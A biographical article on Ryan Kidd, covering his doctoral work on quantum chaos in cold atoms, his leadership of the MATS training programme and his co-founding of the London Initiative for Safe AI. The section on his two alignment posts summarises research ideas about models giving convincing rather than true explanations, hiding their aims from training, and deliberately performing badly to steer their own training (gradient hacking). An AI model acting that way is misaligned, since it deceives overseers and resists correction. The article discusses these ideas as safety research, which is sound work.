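# Ryan Kidd's career: from a physics PhD to leading MATS

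## Physics research in Queensland and first steps in AI alignment

Ryan Kidd is an Australian physicist by training who heads MATS, a programme that trains researchers in AI safety by pairing them with experienced mentors. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, and AI alignment is the part concerned with making those systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Kidd has done some alignment research, but he has spent most of his career on field-building, the work of enlarging a research field by training people, founding organisations and directing money. MATS lists him as its chief executive, president and co-founder. He also co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared research centre, and gives out charitable grants through the funding platform Manifund. He came to this work through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find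 and act on the most effective ways to do good. He discovered the movement as a doctoral student in Brisbane, where he studied how chaos appears in very cold gases.

### Chaos in a gas of cold atoms

In classical physics, a system is chaotic when tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Physicists measure this growth with a number λ, the Lyapunov exponent. After a time t, the gap between two neighbouring paths has grown by a factor of roughly e^(λt), so a positive λ indicates chaos. This test does not carry over to quantum mechanics, because quantum uncertainty rules out perfectly precise starting points, and the obvious substitute, the overlap between two similar quantum states, stays constant while the system is isolated. Physicists therefore have to look for other signs of chaos in quantum systems, and Kidd spent his doctorate studying what those signs might be.

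He worked mainly with the Bose-Hubbard dimer, a model small enough for a computer to solve exactly. It describes a gas of atoms so cold that nearly all of them share one quantum state, held in a trap with two wells. Atoms tunnel between the wells at a rate J, and atoms in the same well interact with a strength U. When the number of atoms N is very large, two quantities describe the gas well enough: the difference in population between the wells and the relative phase of the two halves. These quantities follow regular paths while J is constant, but when J rises and falls over time, some starting points lead to chaotic paths. An experimenter could vary J by raising and lowering the barrier between the wells.

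In *Quantum chaos in a Bose-Hubbard dimer with modulated tunnelling* (2019), Kidd, Olsen and Corney proposed a test for chaos that a laboratory could run. An experimenter would prepare the gas in two slightly different states, let both evolve, and count the atoms in a well. For each state, the counts give the probability of finding any particular number of atoms there. The statistical distance between the two probability distributions distinguishes chaotic from regular evolution. The test worked in exact simulations and also with an approximation that averages thousands of randomly sampled classical paths. The approximation is useful because it needs less computation, and exact calculation soon becomes infeasible for larger systems.

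Simpler signs of chaos were unreliable. The spread in the population difference grew fairly fast in the chaotic region, but also in one of the regular regions. Fragmentation, the loss of atoms from the single shared state, was greatest where the motion was regular, while the chaotic gas kept about 90% of its atoms in that state.

In 2020 Kidd and Corney took up a related problem with Arghavan Safavi-Naini. According to *Quantum thermalisation*, a University of Queensland notice for prospective students, an isolated quantum system evolves in a way that preserves its entropy, yet statistical mechanics says that a disturbance should increase entropy and temperature. The problem is to explain how such a system settles down. In *Thermalisation in a Bose-Hubbard dimer with modulated tunneling*, Kidd, Safavi-Naini and Corney (2020) tracked scrambling, the spread of information from one part of a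 system to the whole. Their measure, a type of "out-of-time-order correlator", starts at zero and, for small disturbances, reduces to the variance of a quantity that can be measured in a laboratory, such as the difference in atom numbers. In the chaotic regime it grew exponentially after a short delay, then levelled off at the value for a gas at infinite temperature. In the regular regime it did neither, so chaos, scrambling and thermalisation seemed to occur together.

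Exponential growth of the correlator does not by itself prove chaos. Other physicists had already found counterexamples, and in *Saddle-point scrambling without thermalisation*, a preprint first posted in October 2020, Kidd, Safavi-Naini and Corney (2021) worked out how to tell chaotic growth from non-chaotic growth. The non-chaotic growth comes from saddle points. A ball resting at the top of a mountain pass is balanced, but the slightest push sends it away faster and faster, although its path is perfectly regular. The two-well gas has a point like this when J is constant and the interactions are strong enough. When the team started the gas there, the correlator grew exponentially without chaos. In their examples, it grew about twice as fast as in the chaotic gas.

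The difference appeared only later. The team solved the model exactly for up to 1,000 atoms. In the chaotic gas, the correlator reached its infinite-temperature value and stayed close to it, whereas at the saddle point it kept oscillating. Those oscillations were about as large as the correlator's highest values, whether there were 10, 100 or 1,000 atoms.

The chaotic gas settles because its starting state mixes a great many energy states, whose phases drift apart. At the saddle point, the starting state consists mostly of a few energy states, so their phases keep coming back into step and the gas returns almost to where it began. Chaos also went with long-run settling in the Dicke model, which describes atomic spins coupled to light, so the contrast is not limited to the two-well gas. Early growth is therefore weak evidence of chaos, and one has to wait to see whether the system settles.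 All three papers rest on theory and simulation, though laboratories can build the two-well gas.

Kidd gave a university seminar on the same distinction, titled *Disentangling chaos, scrambling and thermalisation in ultracold atoms*. The date of the doctorate is less clear. Kidd now gives 2017 to 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, but gave 2022 in an older profile.

### The student group and the MATS pilot

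For most of that time, Kidd also ran his university's effective altruism group. In February 2026 he told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that he had done so for three or four years. That and leadership roles in the scouts were his only experience of managing people before MATS. According to *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, a BlueDot Impact podcast episode from the same winter, discovering effective altruism changed the course of his career.

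Kidd described his worries about AI in an undated profile for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with emerging technologies. He expected AI systems able to do most human tasks within 10 to 20 years. He thought it extremely hard to guarantee that such systems would be safe, because nobody can readily interpret how they work, and he saw enormous commercial and military incentives to deploy them anyway. He doubted that international governance could restrain those incentives.

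Kidd entered AI alignment through AI Safety Fundamentals, an online course that an effective altruism group in Cambridge had just started and that later became the training organisation BlueDot Impact. The organisers of the first MATS programme picked their participants from that course. MATS then belonged to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). Kidd told Haimes that five people took part in the pilot, spending six weeks in a part-time online reading group and then about two months on a research project each. The original mentor was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher. Kidd had read a great deal of work by Hubinger and by Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment theorist, and said that both had influenced him heavily.

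Kidd wrote that in his first month in AI safety, someone told him newcomers must work out "what tier of god-tier you are". He took this to mean that neither his physics doctorate nor three years of running a successful student group qualified him to do AI safety research. He added that he had since had to confront his limits many times in the work, and that he hoped the field could have room for a wider range of people than the remark implied. He does not think AI safety research requires a PhD.

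### Two alignment posts

Kidd's post from the pilot, *Introduction to inaccessible information* (around the end of 2021), explains and extends an idea of Christiano's. A model that predicts very well what Alice will say next may do so using a detailed picture of what she is thinking. People can check the predictions against her words, but they can't check the picture that way. Kidd defines inaccessible information, roughly, as any information that a model has and an outsider cannot reliably learn.

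An obvious remedy is to train the model to explain itself, but most of the post is about why this might fail. The person rewarding the explanations often cannot tell a true one from one that is merely convincing, so training may teach the model to give whatever explanation is most convincing. Kidd saw two reasons this could happen. Producing convincing answers may be the simpler policy, because a truthful model must also translate its internal information into human terms. A true explanation also sometimes looks wrong. In his example, a model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream. It bases the prediction on Bob refusing every third day, but "Bob refuses ice cream on cold days, and today is cold" sounds more plausible.

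Two further obstacles could arise even if no one rewarded wrong answers. A model that had acquired its own aims might hide them to keep training from changing them. An honest model might use concepts that people lack. For example, if Alice is coughing because of exotic nanobots, and the people questioning the model don't know what nanobots are, it may just report that she is ill.

Kidd concluded that powerful systems will probably be inaccessible by default, since rich internal information gives a competitive advantage and making it legible takes extra training. He thought a general solution would do much to align AI built with familiar methods, but left open whether it was necessary. He also applied the argument to a project just announced by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit. The project aimed to train an AI to narrate role-playing games and explain its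 reasoning, using examples written by people. Kidd expected that its explanations would not necessarily be true, and that the system might also produce fiction for the people inspecting it.

One reader objected that examples like the nanobots are slightly unfair because they describe the missing information as if the computer already contained it. The reader argued that it would be better to start by designing a system that represents what we want it to represent. Kidd replied that such a system might lose out to rivals that represent the world in more alien ways, and added that he was "very new to this field". Their views ended up fairly close. The reader saw no sharp distinction between adding an explaining module to a finished AI and designing one in from the start, and Kidd's argument does not depend on that distinction.

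In his second post, *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?* (10 April 2022), Kidd asked whether evolution had already produced something like gradient hacking in the peacock's tail. Hubinger had described in *Gradient hacking* how a deceptive model might steer its own training. Training adjusts a model step by step in whatever direction improves its score, so a model could protect its aims by deliberately performing badly whenever an adjustment threatened them.

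Peahens may have come to prefer large tails because a male who survives with one is probably agile and good at finding food. Sons inherit the tail and attract more mates, which reinforces the preference, and tails grow until the harm to survival outweighs the mating advantage. As in gradient hacking, local pressure keeps the process from reaching a better result, here a smaller tail. Kidd still concluded that this was not gradient hacking, because no agent directs the process. But he warned that a search that improves things in small steps might produce something much like gradient hacking without any scheming. He suggested that researchers therefore should not assume that a dominant trait in an AI system serves some purpose.

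He advised making the pressure of training stronger than any pressure the model can exert from within, just as harsher predation would shrink peacocks' tails. The analogy is weakest here, because a model that could hack its gradients might resist more as the pressure increased, whereas peahens do not respond to what predators do. Kidd pointed out that evolution is probably much noisier than neural network training and more likely to get stuck, and he left open whether training would go wrong to the same degree. He proposed adapting ecological models to study the question in very small AI systems.

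Neither post reports an experiment, and both start from other people's concepts. That fits how Kidd described himself as a physicist to Haimes, as an "iterator" who forms and tests new hypotheses within established theories rather than inventing new paradigms.

Kidd told Haimes that he didn't stay in research because neither his doctoral work nor his alignment work had involved as much contact with people as he wanted. He called himself somewhat extroverted and said he enjoys working with others. According to BlueDot Impact, he also came to believe that he would have more impact by building infrastructure than by publishing papers. Both accounts date from 2026, long after MATS had succeeded, so hindsight may have shaped them. Kidd acknowledged some luck, telling Haimes that it "just so happened" that his first startup worked.

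During the pilot, Kidd travelled to Berkeley, met the organisers and gave them a list of recommendations for running the programme. They invited him to help with the next round, and he was soon running MATS with Christian Smith. On 27 April 2022, seventeen days after the post about peacocks, he published the announcement of that year's programme.

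## Taking over and expanding MATS

Kidd, Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang wrote the April 2022 announcement, according to Longterm Wiki's *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*. Warlop and Zhang were the organisers Kidd had met in Berkeley, and they had run the pilot. ARM Fund's *Viktor Warlop, Oliver Zhang*, the record of a grant for the second programme, notes that they had also worked on hackathons and summer research programmes for SERI. Kidd's recommendations were about how he would have run the pilot himself.

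Kidd told Haimes that Zhang then left to found the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, with Dan Hendrycks, while Warlop stayed to help run one more programme. Christian Smith joined soon afterwards, in June 2022 according to The Org's *Christian Smith*. Smith had studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford, and MATS's *Christian Smith* also lists research at CERN and several jobs in operations. In October, Kidd, Warlop and Smith (2022) announced the third programme in *SERI MATS Program*, so Warlop was still involved then.

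In the summer of 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was paying for a great deal of AI safety work through its Future Fund, and Kidd remembers almost everyone getting their projects funded. FTX collapsed that November. MATS had never taken its money, and Kidd counts MATS among the few field-building projects of that summer to survive. He credits this partly to the ordinary safeguards he and Smith insisted on, such as an HR department and a community health policy, which some other projects regarded as restrictions. He thinks it mattered more that he studied how the programme's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), made its decisions. Open Philanthropy recommended three early grants for MATS, totalling $195,000.

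### Names and titles

MATS first stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars". Zhang explained in SERI's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* that the pilot was meant to get more people working on alignment theory. The name later became "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", which suited a programme that no longer trained only theorists. The *MATS Program* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, still used this name in December 2024. By 18 March 2026, when Kidd last edited the entry, it gave the current name, "Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security".

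MATS's link with SERI ended earlier. The October 2022 announcement still described MATS as a SERI programme, but in November 2023 The AGI Show's *Accelerated training to become an AI safety researcher* introduced it as "previously 'SERI MATS'". MATS is now an independent public charity, MATS Research.

In February 2026, Kidd and Smith were co-executive directors of MATS. By November, MATS listed Kidd as chief executive and president and Smith as chief operating officer, which made Kidd the sole head, at least on paper. It called both of them co-founders.

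The title "co-founder" is also recent. In February, Kidd's and Smith's MATS pages listed them as co-founders of the London Initiative for Safe AI, but not of MATS. Neither of them started the pilot, and Kidd called Zhang a co-founder when he told Haimes the story. The title makes sense if it refers to the independent organisation that Kidd and Smith built out of SERI's programme.

### How MATS works and how it grew

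A MATS fellow spends about three months on a research project with a mentor, usually in Berkeley or London. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists a stipend of $1,250 a week, housing or a housing allowance, meals, and $2,000 a week for computing. Each fellow also has a research manager, who helps define the project and keep it moving.

Partway through the program, fellows submit a plan describing the danger they are trying to reduce, how their research would help, and what they will do next. Whether they can stay for another 6 to 12 months of funded research depends largely on this plan and their mentor's opinion. More than 80% of fellows get an extension.

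After the small pilot, the second programme had about 30 participants. The fifth, in the winter of 2023–24, had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, as Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported. By April 2024 MATS had supported 213 scholars and 47 mentors, and by January 2026 it had 446 alumni. In September 2026 MATS reported 631 participants since late 2021. The latest cohort finished on 4 December 2026 after ten weeks. It was the first with a track on biosecurity and one on founding organisations and field-building, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. The next cohort starts on 19 January 2027 and returns to twelve weeks.

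Getting into MATS has become harder. Kidd once gave the acceptance rate as about 15%, and in February 2026 he put it at about 7%. For the summer 2026 programme, about 2,200 people applied and MATS made about 120 offers, or roughly 5%. A language model graded the first two stages, and about 600 applicants then applied to particular mentors.

In May 2026 MATS (2026) analysed several years of applications and found that they were a poor guide to how fellows would do. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in, with a random successful applicant outscoring a random unsuccessful one 70–78% of the time. But the scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. This may be partly a statistical artefact, because mentors rate only the people who got in, whose scores probably vary less. Still, everything in the application together explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in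 ratings, depending on the cohort.

Kidd told Haimes that selection does more for MATS than training does, and that MATS rarely turns away very good people. The second claim is hard to check because mentors don't rate the work of the people MATS rejects.

The careers of alumni are the main evidence that the programme works. In its call for the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS reported that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security, and that 10% of alumni had co-founded active AI safety startups. Many of them might have done so without MATS. Kidd has argued that the fair comparison is with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor. He also said that alumni who already had experience in AI safety generally thought MATS much better than their other options, or critical for finding collaborators. Their testimony is useful, but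 it comes from people who were admitted and chose to attend. Kidd acknowledged to Haimes that it's still hard to know what would have happened without the programme.

### Choosing the mentors

Kidd chose the mentors for the second programme himself. He mostly picked people whose writing had influenced him during the pilot, or who were often at the Berkeley office where he spent his time. He later thought this was a very arbitrary way to determine the future of a field. The programme had 30 participants and soon had money for 60. Because the field was so young, the research directions MATS favoured early on could have a lasting effect.

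So Kidd handed much of the choice of mentors to a committee of experts, modelled on the funder, Open Philanthropy. He worked out as best he could how it decided what research to support, then recruited the kind of experts it consulted. He told Haimes that he had tried to copy the funder's reasoning from the beginning. The formal committee came later; an advisory board for mentor selection was still only planned when MATS reviewed its winter 2023–24 programme. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, took over Kidd's first version and, in Kidd's view, made it much better.

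MATS has published an account of how the process worked for winter 2024–25, when 87 prospective mentors applied. Together they asked for 223 scholars, but there were places for only about 80. The staff listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30, and recruited 12. Each adviser rated applicants from 1 to 10, mostly those in fields the adviser knew, and the typical applicant received four ratings. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some applicants who averaged between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected its sample of advisers was biased.

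MATS calls this a "chain of trust". The staff choose advisers, the advisers choose mentors, the mentors choose scholars, and the scholars often choose the project. Each decision goes to someone who knows more about it than the staff do, though the staff keep some say throughout. These choices changed the balance of research. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, accounted for 28% of mentor applicants but 18% of accepted mentors, while oversight and control rose from 21% to 29%.

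By summer 2026, MATS had 275 prospective mentors and 30 advisers. It accepted roughly the top 10% of the mentors outright and rejected the bottom 40%. For those in between, it looked at how past fellows and staff had rated returning mentors and which research areas needed more support.

One reader of the 2024–25 account objected that outsiders could not judge the chain of trust from statistics about unnamed advisers. MATS replied that anonymity made ratings more honest, as in academic peer review. The reader answered that anonymous review is a recent invention with a poor record, and suggested letting advisers choose whether to be named. MATS later gave them that choice, and ten of the twelve agreed to be named. The list helps outsiders judge the advisers, but it also shows that they come from a small circle. At least four of the ten, Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Marius Hobbhahn and Neel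 Nanda, have also been MATS mentors. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves.

Haimes also suggested that if MATS picked mentors by copying its funder's judgement, it might be choosing research to get funded. Kidd rejected this. He agreed that in the early days the funder's grant managers had discussed with MATS what research they wanted to support. But for at least the last two and a half years, he said, MATS had made its own choices without consulting Coefficient Giving, which trusted the process and had increased its funding over time. Other funders had been more particular about what their money supported, partly because they wanted to fill gaps that Coefficient Giving had left. MATS's other donors in 2024 included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Foresight Institute, and it also received donations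 through Manifund.

This is a good answer to the charge that the funder interferes. It is a weaker answer to the concern that MATS and its funder could make the same mistakes because they rely on similar experts. The checks Kidd described have the same problem. To judge whether alumni have gone to good organisations, MATS can ask its selection committee which organisations are good, or look at which ones Coefficient Giving supports. Citations come from a wider group, but they measure academic influence, and a paper can be influential without making AI safer.

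### A spread of bets

Kidd thinks of the research at MATS as a portfolio. In the summer 2026 round, the staff listed research agendas that they thought deserved a boost, added mentors to cover them, and filled the remaining places on merit. Most of the portfolio is more conventional than long-shot research, but Kidd pointed out that twenty long shots can together make up a large part of it.

MATS has had mentors working on whether AI systems could be sentient, on totalitarian uses of AI, and on the possibility that people gradually lose their influence over society. The philosopher Will MacAskill has recently mentored research on how people might flourish in a world with advanced AI. MATS still focuses mainly on catastrophic risk. Kidd tells those who doubt this risk that most of the research also makes AI more reliable, so it would be useful even if AI never threatened a catastrophe.

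How many research ideas to pursue at once depends partly on how soon advanced AI will arrive. Researchers can work carefully through one idea after another if it is far off, but they have to try many at once if it is close. MATS said in 2023 that it had been taking the second approach since summer 2022, as far as the supply of mentors and scholars allowed, and that its managers already expected advanced AI fairly soon.

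In February 2026 Kidd advised newcomers not to fixate on the shortest forecasts. He cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI roughly as capable as people in all areas, was then 2033. He said it arrives later than that in half of all futures, which leaves time for a PhD or a career in government. Haimes pointed out that this was half of Metaculus forecasters, not half of all futures, and Kidd accepted the correction. He treated 2033 as a reasonable date to plan around and offered no forecast of his own.

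Leading forecasts have shortened since then. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless development was deliberately slowed. Kidd does not seem to have publicly given a newer date. Shorter timelines would strengthen the case for working on many agendas at once. They would also reduce the value of long-shot research that needs five years, and weaken his advice about taking time for a PhD.

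### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

Kidd also had to consider what kinds of people the field needed. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which he posted on 24 May 2024, drew on interviews with 31 leaders and hiring managers at AI safety organisations. It sorted the people they wanted into "connectors", "iterators" and "amplifiers".

Connectors combine ideas from different fields and open up new lines of research. Kidd's example is Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Asked how he would produce more people like himself, Shlegeris said he would have them read about game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology. Iterators, like Kidd in his physics days, work within an existing approach. Amplifiers help other people get more done by managing researchers and projects. They know enough to read the papers, though they may not do research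 themselves. The nearest job in the technology industry is technical program manager.

Kidd says that organisations with about 10 to 30 full-time staff most need amplifiers, and that larger ones want them almost as much as iterators. He sees himself as an amplifier, but few MATS alumni have taken such jobs, and he thinks the field has no good way to train people for them. He does not think operations staff in general are in short supply. MATS hires only 2–3% of applicants for its operations roles, and he considers operations a different job that needs less technical experience.

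Haimes wondered whether the field was training too many iterators, which a friend of his had compared to training paralegals instead of lawyers. He had also worked with one or two MATS alumni who were technically strong but weaker than he wanted at forming hypotheses and testing them rigorously. Kidd thought the comparison underrated iterators, who need good judgement about which questions to pursue. He said leading connectors and people who run labs tell him they already have more ideas than people to carry them out.

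That is good evidence of who existing organisations want to hire, but weaker evidence of what the field needs, because people who run labs have usually settled on an approach already. Someone who thought all the current approaches were hopeless would want something quite different from MATS. Kidd replies that such people's arguments are so general that they could rule out anything, including whatever new idea they hope for.

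He conceded more about the alumni. He said that mentors differ a lot in how much they teach about forming hypotheses, and that workshops cannot fully make up for a mentor who teaches little. He had read widely on how people develop research judgement but had found no solid method for teaching it, and the best he could suggest was more practice.

### Can the field grow too fast?

Kidd remembers a memo arguing against "mass movement building" in AI safety that went around after the early programmes. The fear was that a young field would take in many people who did not understand it, and that they would publish bad ideas which the public would pick up. In a 2023 reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, MATS called such concerns "real and important" and discussed three of them.

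Critics said there would not be enough jobs. MATS answered that three alumni had already started teams or organisations that were hiring, that growing interest in AI would bring in more employers and funders, and that alumni who went back to universities or industry could still be useful. The later employment figures mostly support this answer, at least for the people MATS accepts.

Another concern was that MATS would bring people into AI who then made the technology more powerful instead of safer. According to MATS, the typical scholar was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and most would have worked in AI anyway. MATS paid less than an industry internship, which made it less attractive to people mainly after money. It also estimated that one additional typical scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers,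 because most capabilities research was irrelevant and safety had more easy gains left. Much of the argument rests on this ratio, which is a guess. The argument also assumes that safety research does not itself make AI more capable.

The last concern was that scholars would simply adopt their mentors' opinions. MATS told them to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how a mentor thinks without assuming the mentor is right. It invited speakers who disagreed with one another and housed scholars from different research groups together, and some scholars changed mentors when their interests diverged. These measures make disagreement easier, but scholars still have reasons to agree with their mentors, who choose them and whose opinion counts when MATS decides who gets an extension.

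Haimes raised a problem that the 2023 reply had not addressed. When a field recruits widely, many people become convinced that AI is an urgent problem, but the field has no place for most of them. He counted himself among those who could not get the support they needed, partly because he was not going to move to the San Francisco Bay Area. Kidd said that MATS had always accepted some remote participants, but acknowledged that it picks the strongest people rather than those it would improve the most. He reasons that mentors are the field's main shortage and that the strongest people can become mentors soonest. Some fellows have gone on to mentor in AI Safety Camp and SPAR, which offer research projects that demand less commitment. MATS also gives other training programmes the names of prospective mentors it considers excellent but has no room for. Kidd estimates that there are at least 100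 of them.

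## Co-founding the London Initiative for Safe AI and advising new organisations

Some MATS alumni were already starting organisations that would hire others, and Kidd co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) in 2023 to try to make this easier. Independent researchers, small organisations and training programmes work there side by side. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues wrote in the centre's announcement that many strong researchers still struggled to find AI safety jobs after MATS or a relevant PhD. These researchers could continue independently, but the team thought that people got less done working alone.

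Anyone who wanted to start an organisation also had to find co-founders and early staff without a large network, and set up a legal entity to receive grants. In an ordinary office they could not easily discuss sensitive research or ask a neighbour to spend ten minutes criticising a new idea. The team said that no other office in London hosted only AI safety professionals. The non-profit Arcadia Impact also has a London office that takes some AI safety researchers, but its co-director, Joe Hardie, said that it has a wider focus and that most of its users come as individuals, whereas LISA hosts whole organisations and training programmes.

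### Why London

LISA's founders said that London was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI labs had offices. Many researchers and engineers there wanted to work on AI safety but could not or did not want to move to California because of visas, partners or family. The UK government had hosted the first AI safety summit, set up an AI Safety Institute and made immigration easier for researchers, which was also one reason MATS ran cohorts in London. Officials and researchers were within half an hour of each other. Having a hub in London partly addresses Haimes's complaint about the Bay Area, but only for people who can get to London.

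The first tenants included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception, and Leap Labs, a start-up that studies how models work. BlueDot Impact ran its courses from the office, which also hosted the London extension of MATS and ARENA, a programme that teaches the engineering skills needed for alignment research.

LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* gives examples of what the tenants gained. Leap Labs met its first full-time research hire, an ARENA graduate, in the office. A MATS scholar took a job with another tenant, and BlueDot found teachers at short notice for workshops with the UK government. The founders had hoped for meetings like these, but the testimonials were part of a funding request, and four of the five people who wrote them sat on LISA's advisory board.

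LISA also listed five recent papers by people who worked mainly from its offices. Four came out in September 2023, the month LISA opened, so most of the work on them must have happened earlier.

### What Kidd did

In its funding request on Manifund, LISA listed Kidd and Smith as unpaid non-executive directors. Mike Brozowski, who had managed MATS's business operations in London, directed LISA's operations. James Fox, who was finishing a doctorate in computer science at Oxford, set the research strategy. Joe Murray ran the centre day to day, and Nina Wolff-Ingham managed the office. Fox, Brozowski and the advisory board decided who could join.

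The announcement credits all six team members and five advisers with having "contributed significantly" to the founding. It is unclear who first proposed LISA or how much of the early work Kidd did. His largest contribution may have been MATS, which gave LISA two of its staff and one of its first tenants. LISA also drew on MATS's experience of choosing mentors and scholars when it assessed applicants.

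One profile of Kidd dates the founding to March 2023, six months before the centre opened. The Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* dates the company's incorporation to 19 June 2023 and its change of name to 24 October. The founders therefore most likely began work in March and had space ready for researchers in September.

Kidd has stayed on the board longer than the other founders. Smith, Fox and Brozowski resigned as directors on 25 July 2024, according to Endole's *Safe Ai London Ltd*, a summary of company records. LISA was then preparing to become a charity, which it did in January 2025. English charities cannot normally pay their trustees. That would explain why Fox and Brozowski left the board while keeping their jobs, but not why Smith left, since he was unpaid. In 2026 the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* listed six trustees, including Kidd, the chair Charles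 Ciumei KC, and Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI.

### The founders' worries, and what LISA became

The announcement discussed several ways that LISA could fail, including that its residents might do worse research than expected. The team planned to admit mainly people with a good record, review their work regularly, and support many different lines of research so that they would not all fail together. The team still expected some of the ideas to fail.

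The best researchers might also prefer jobs in industry. The team replied that it would count a resident's move to a safety job at an AI company as a success, and that companies neglected many research agendas. Counting such moves as successes is reasonable for a centre that helps people into careers, but it means losing its best people to such jobs would not count against LISA.

Another worry was that the government's AI Safety Institute would make LISA redundant. The team called this a misconception, because the institute concentrated on evaluating the most advanced models while LISA would house fundamental research. This somewhat overstated the difference, since Apollo, one of LISA's main tenants, also evaluated models and was a partner of the institute. A better answer is that a government institute does not provide desks, meals and neighbours for small independent organisations.

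Another concern, from a reader of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, was that LISA's plan had many stages and the last ones relied on a single route to safer AI, so delays could add up while AI advanced quickly. A second reader welcomed the centre as a place for policy meetings and wanted more room for legal and political researchers. LISA replied that it had no fixed split between technical and other members.

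Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants paid for LISA's first six months. LISA then asked for $1.22 million a year to staff and run a basic office for 120 researchers, or $3.74 million to also subsidise desks and pay ten research fellows. Open Philanthropy recommended £640,000 over two years in *London Initiative for Safe AI London coworking space* and added £563,600 in *London Initiative for Safe AI general support*. The two grants totalled about $1.56 million, enough for roughly 15 months of the cheaper plan, though LISA also charged long-term residents.

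By early 2025 the office housed researchers affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities. LISA had five full-time staff and was advertising for its first chief executive. Brozowski and Fox had led it jointly until then. It still described the shared office as its primary project. The office had moved from Commercial Road to the Old Street area, which the team had recommended for its train links to Oxford, Cambridge and the continent.

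LISA had also become a venue for public events by 2026, with research talks, hackathons and a conversation with MacAskill. At one evening of five-minute talks, the question for speakers was *If AI safety achieves one thing before 2027, what should it be?*

### The case for founders

Kidd has also advised new organisations, and in early 2026 he listed five such roles. Two are with Halcyon Futures and Catalyze Impact, incubators that help founders start organisations, and a third is with Pivotal Research, which runs a research programme. Catalyze and Pivotal have both run programmes at LISA. The other two are with AI Safety ANZ, which covers Australia and New Zealand, and BASE. How much work he does for each is unclear. He has also funded a pilot incubator through Manifund.

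Kidd set out the argument behind this work in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). He called the post "hot takes" with less support than he would have liked, credited ChatGPT as co-author, and acknowledged a conflict of interest because he is a founder and field-builder. He also recommended incubators, including the two he was advising a few months later.

Kidd's first premise is that a good founder adds more than one person's research by creating jobs or training for many others. A later version of *AI safety undervalues founders* reports that applications to be a MATS mentor were growing 2.2 times a year and applications to be a fellow 1.8 times, while the number of researchers in the field grew only 1.25 times. Kidd wanted the field to grow between 10 and 100 times in eight years. At 1.25 times a year, it would grow about sixfold. Tenfold growth would require about 1.33 times a year,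 and hundredfold growth about 1.78. By these figures, training places and jobs have not kept up with applications, but some of the extra applications may come from people who are less committed or who apply to several programmes.

His second premise is that people who worry about AI catastrophe tend to be sceptical, cautious and drawn to theory, while founders have to take risks and win over investors. The field therefore has to make an effort to attract founders.

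Kidd argued that it does the opposite, because status, pay and access to good offices and advisers go mainly to researchers, who also have a clearer path to funding. He acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals covered new organisations, but thought that its emphasis on individuals overshadowed this. Some funders had also deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations. He wanted calls aimed explicitly at founders, with examples of the organisations funders would like to see.

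Kidd thought this was urgent because AI safety was becoming a mainstream concern, and worse organisations might otherwise take the money and attention. He also rejected the idea that great founders succeed without help, citing his own experience. Without the connections he made at Icecone, a workshop Lightcone Infrastructure held in the winter of 2021–22, he would probably have found it hard to expand MATS.

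### What readers objected to

The longest exchange was with a reader who had a lot of experience evaluating grants and wanted more people to start organisations, but found Kidd's arguments weak. The reader argued that a shortage of founders was not limiting the field's size, because large employers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind could already absorb plenty of talent. The reader also thought that the best founders had usually written a lot and developed their own understanding of the problem, and that inexperienced ones would probably end up selling AI companies training environments only loosely related to safety.

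Kidd had written that he did not really understand the fear that rapid growth would dilute the field, because programmes and funders could keep their standards high. The reader replied that filtering gets harder as a field grows, because people who want to get in learn what the selectors look for, which makes the signs of quality less reliable. The reader cited MATS as an example, saying that its typical participant had got worse over several cohorts and that half of the participants could not explain why AI might threaten human survival.

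Kidd strongly disagreed. MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but 4.3% in summer 2025, and he said that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved. The reader pointed out that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were gaming the process, and that ratings might rise because newer mentors mostly wanted machine-learning skill. MATS later found that coding scores barely predict mentors' ratings, which makes the improved coding scores less reassuring.

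Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth programmes gave a more mixed account in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. They said the fourth had more very impressive people, but also more very weak ones. They also said most people in the eighth were worried about existential risk, though some had hardly thought about it. Kidd said that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy than they did three years earlier, which he considered a good thing. So technical skill may well have improved while understanding of the larger problem declined, which would count as dilution if the field needs that understanding more.

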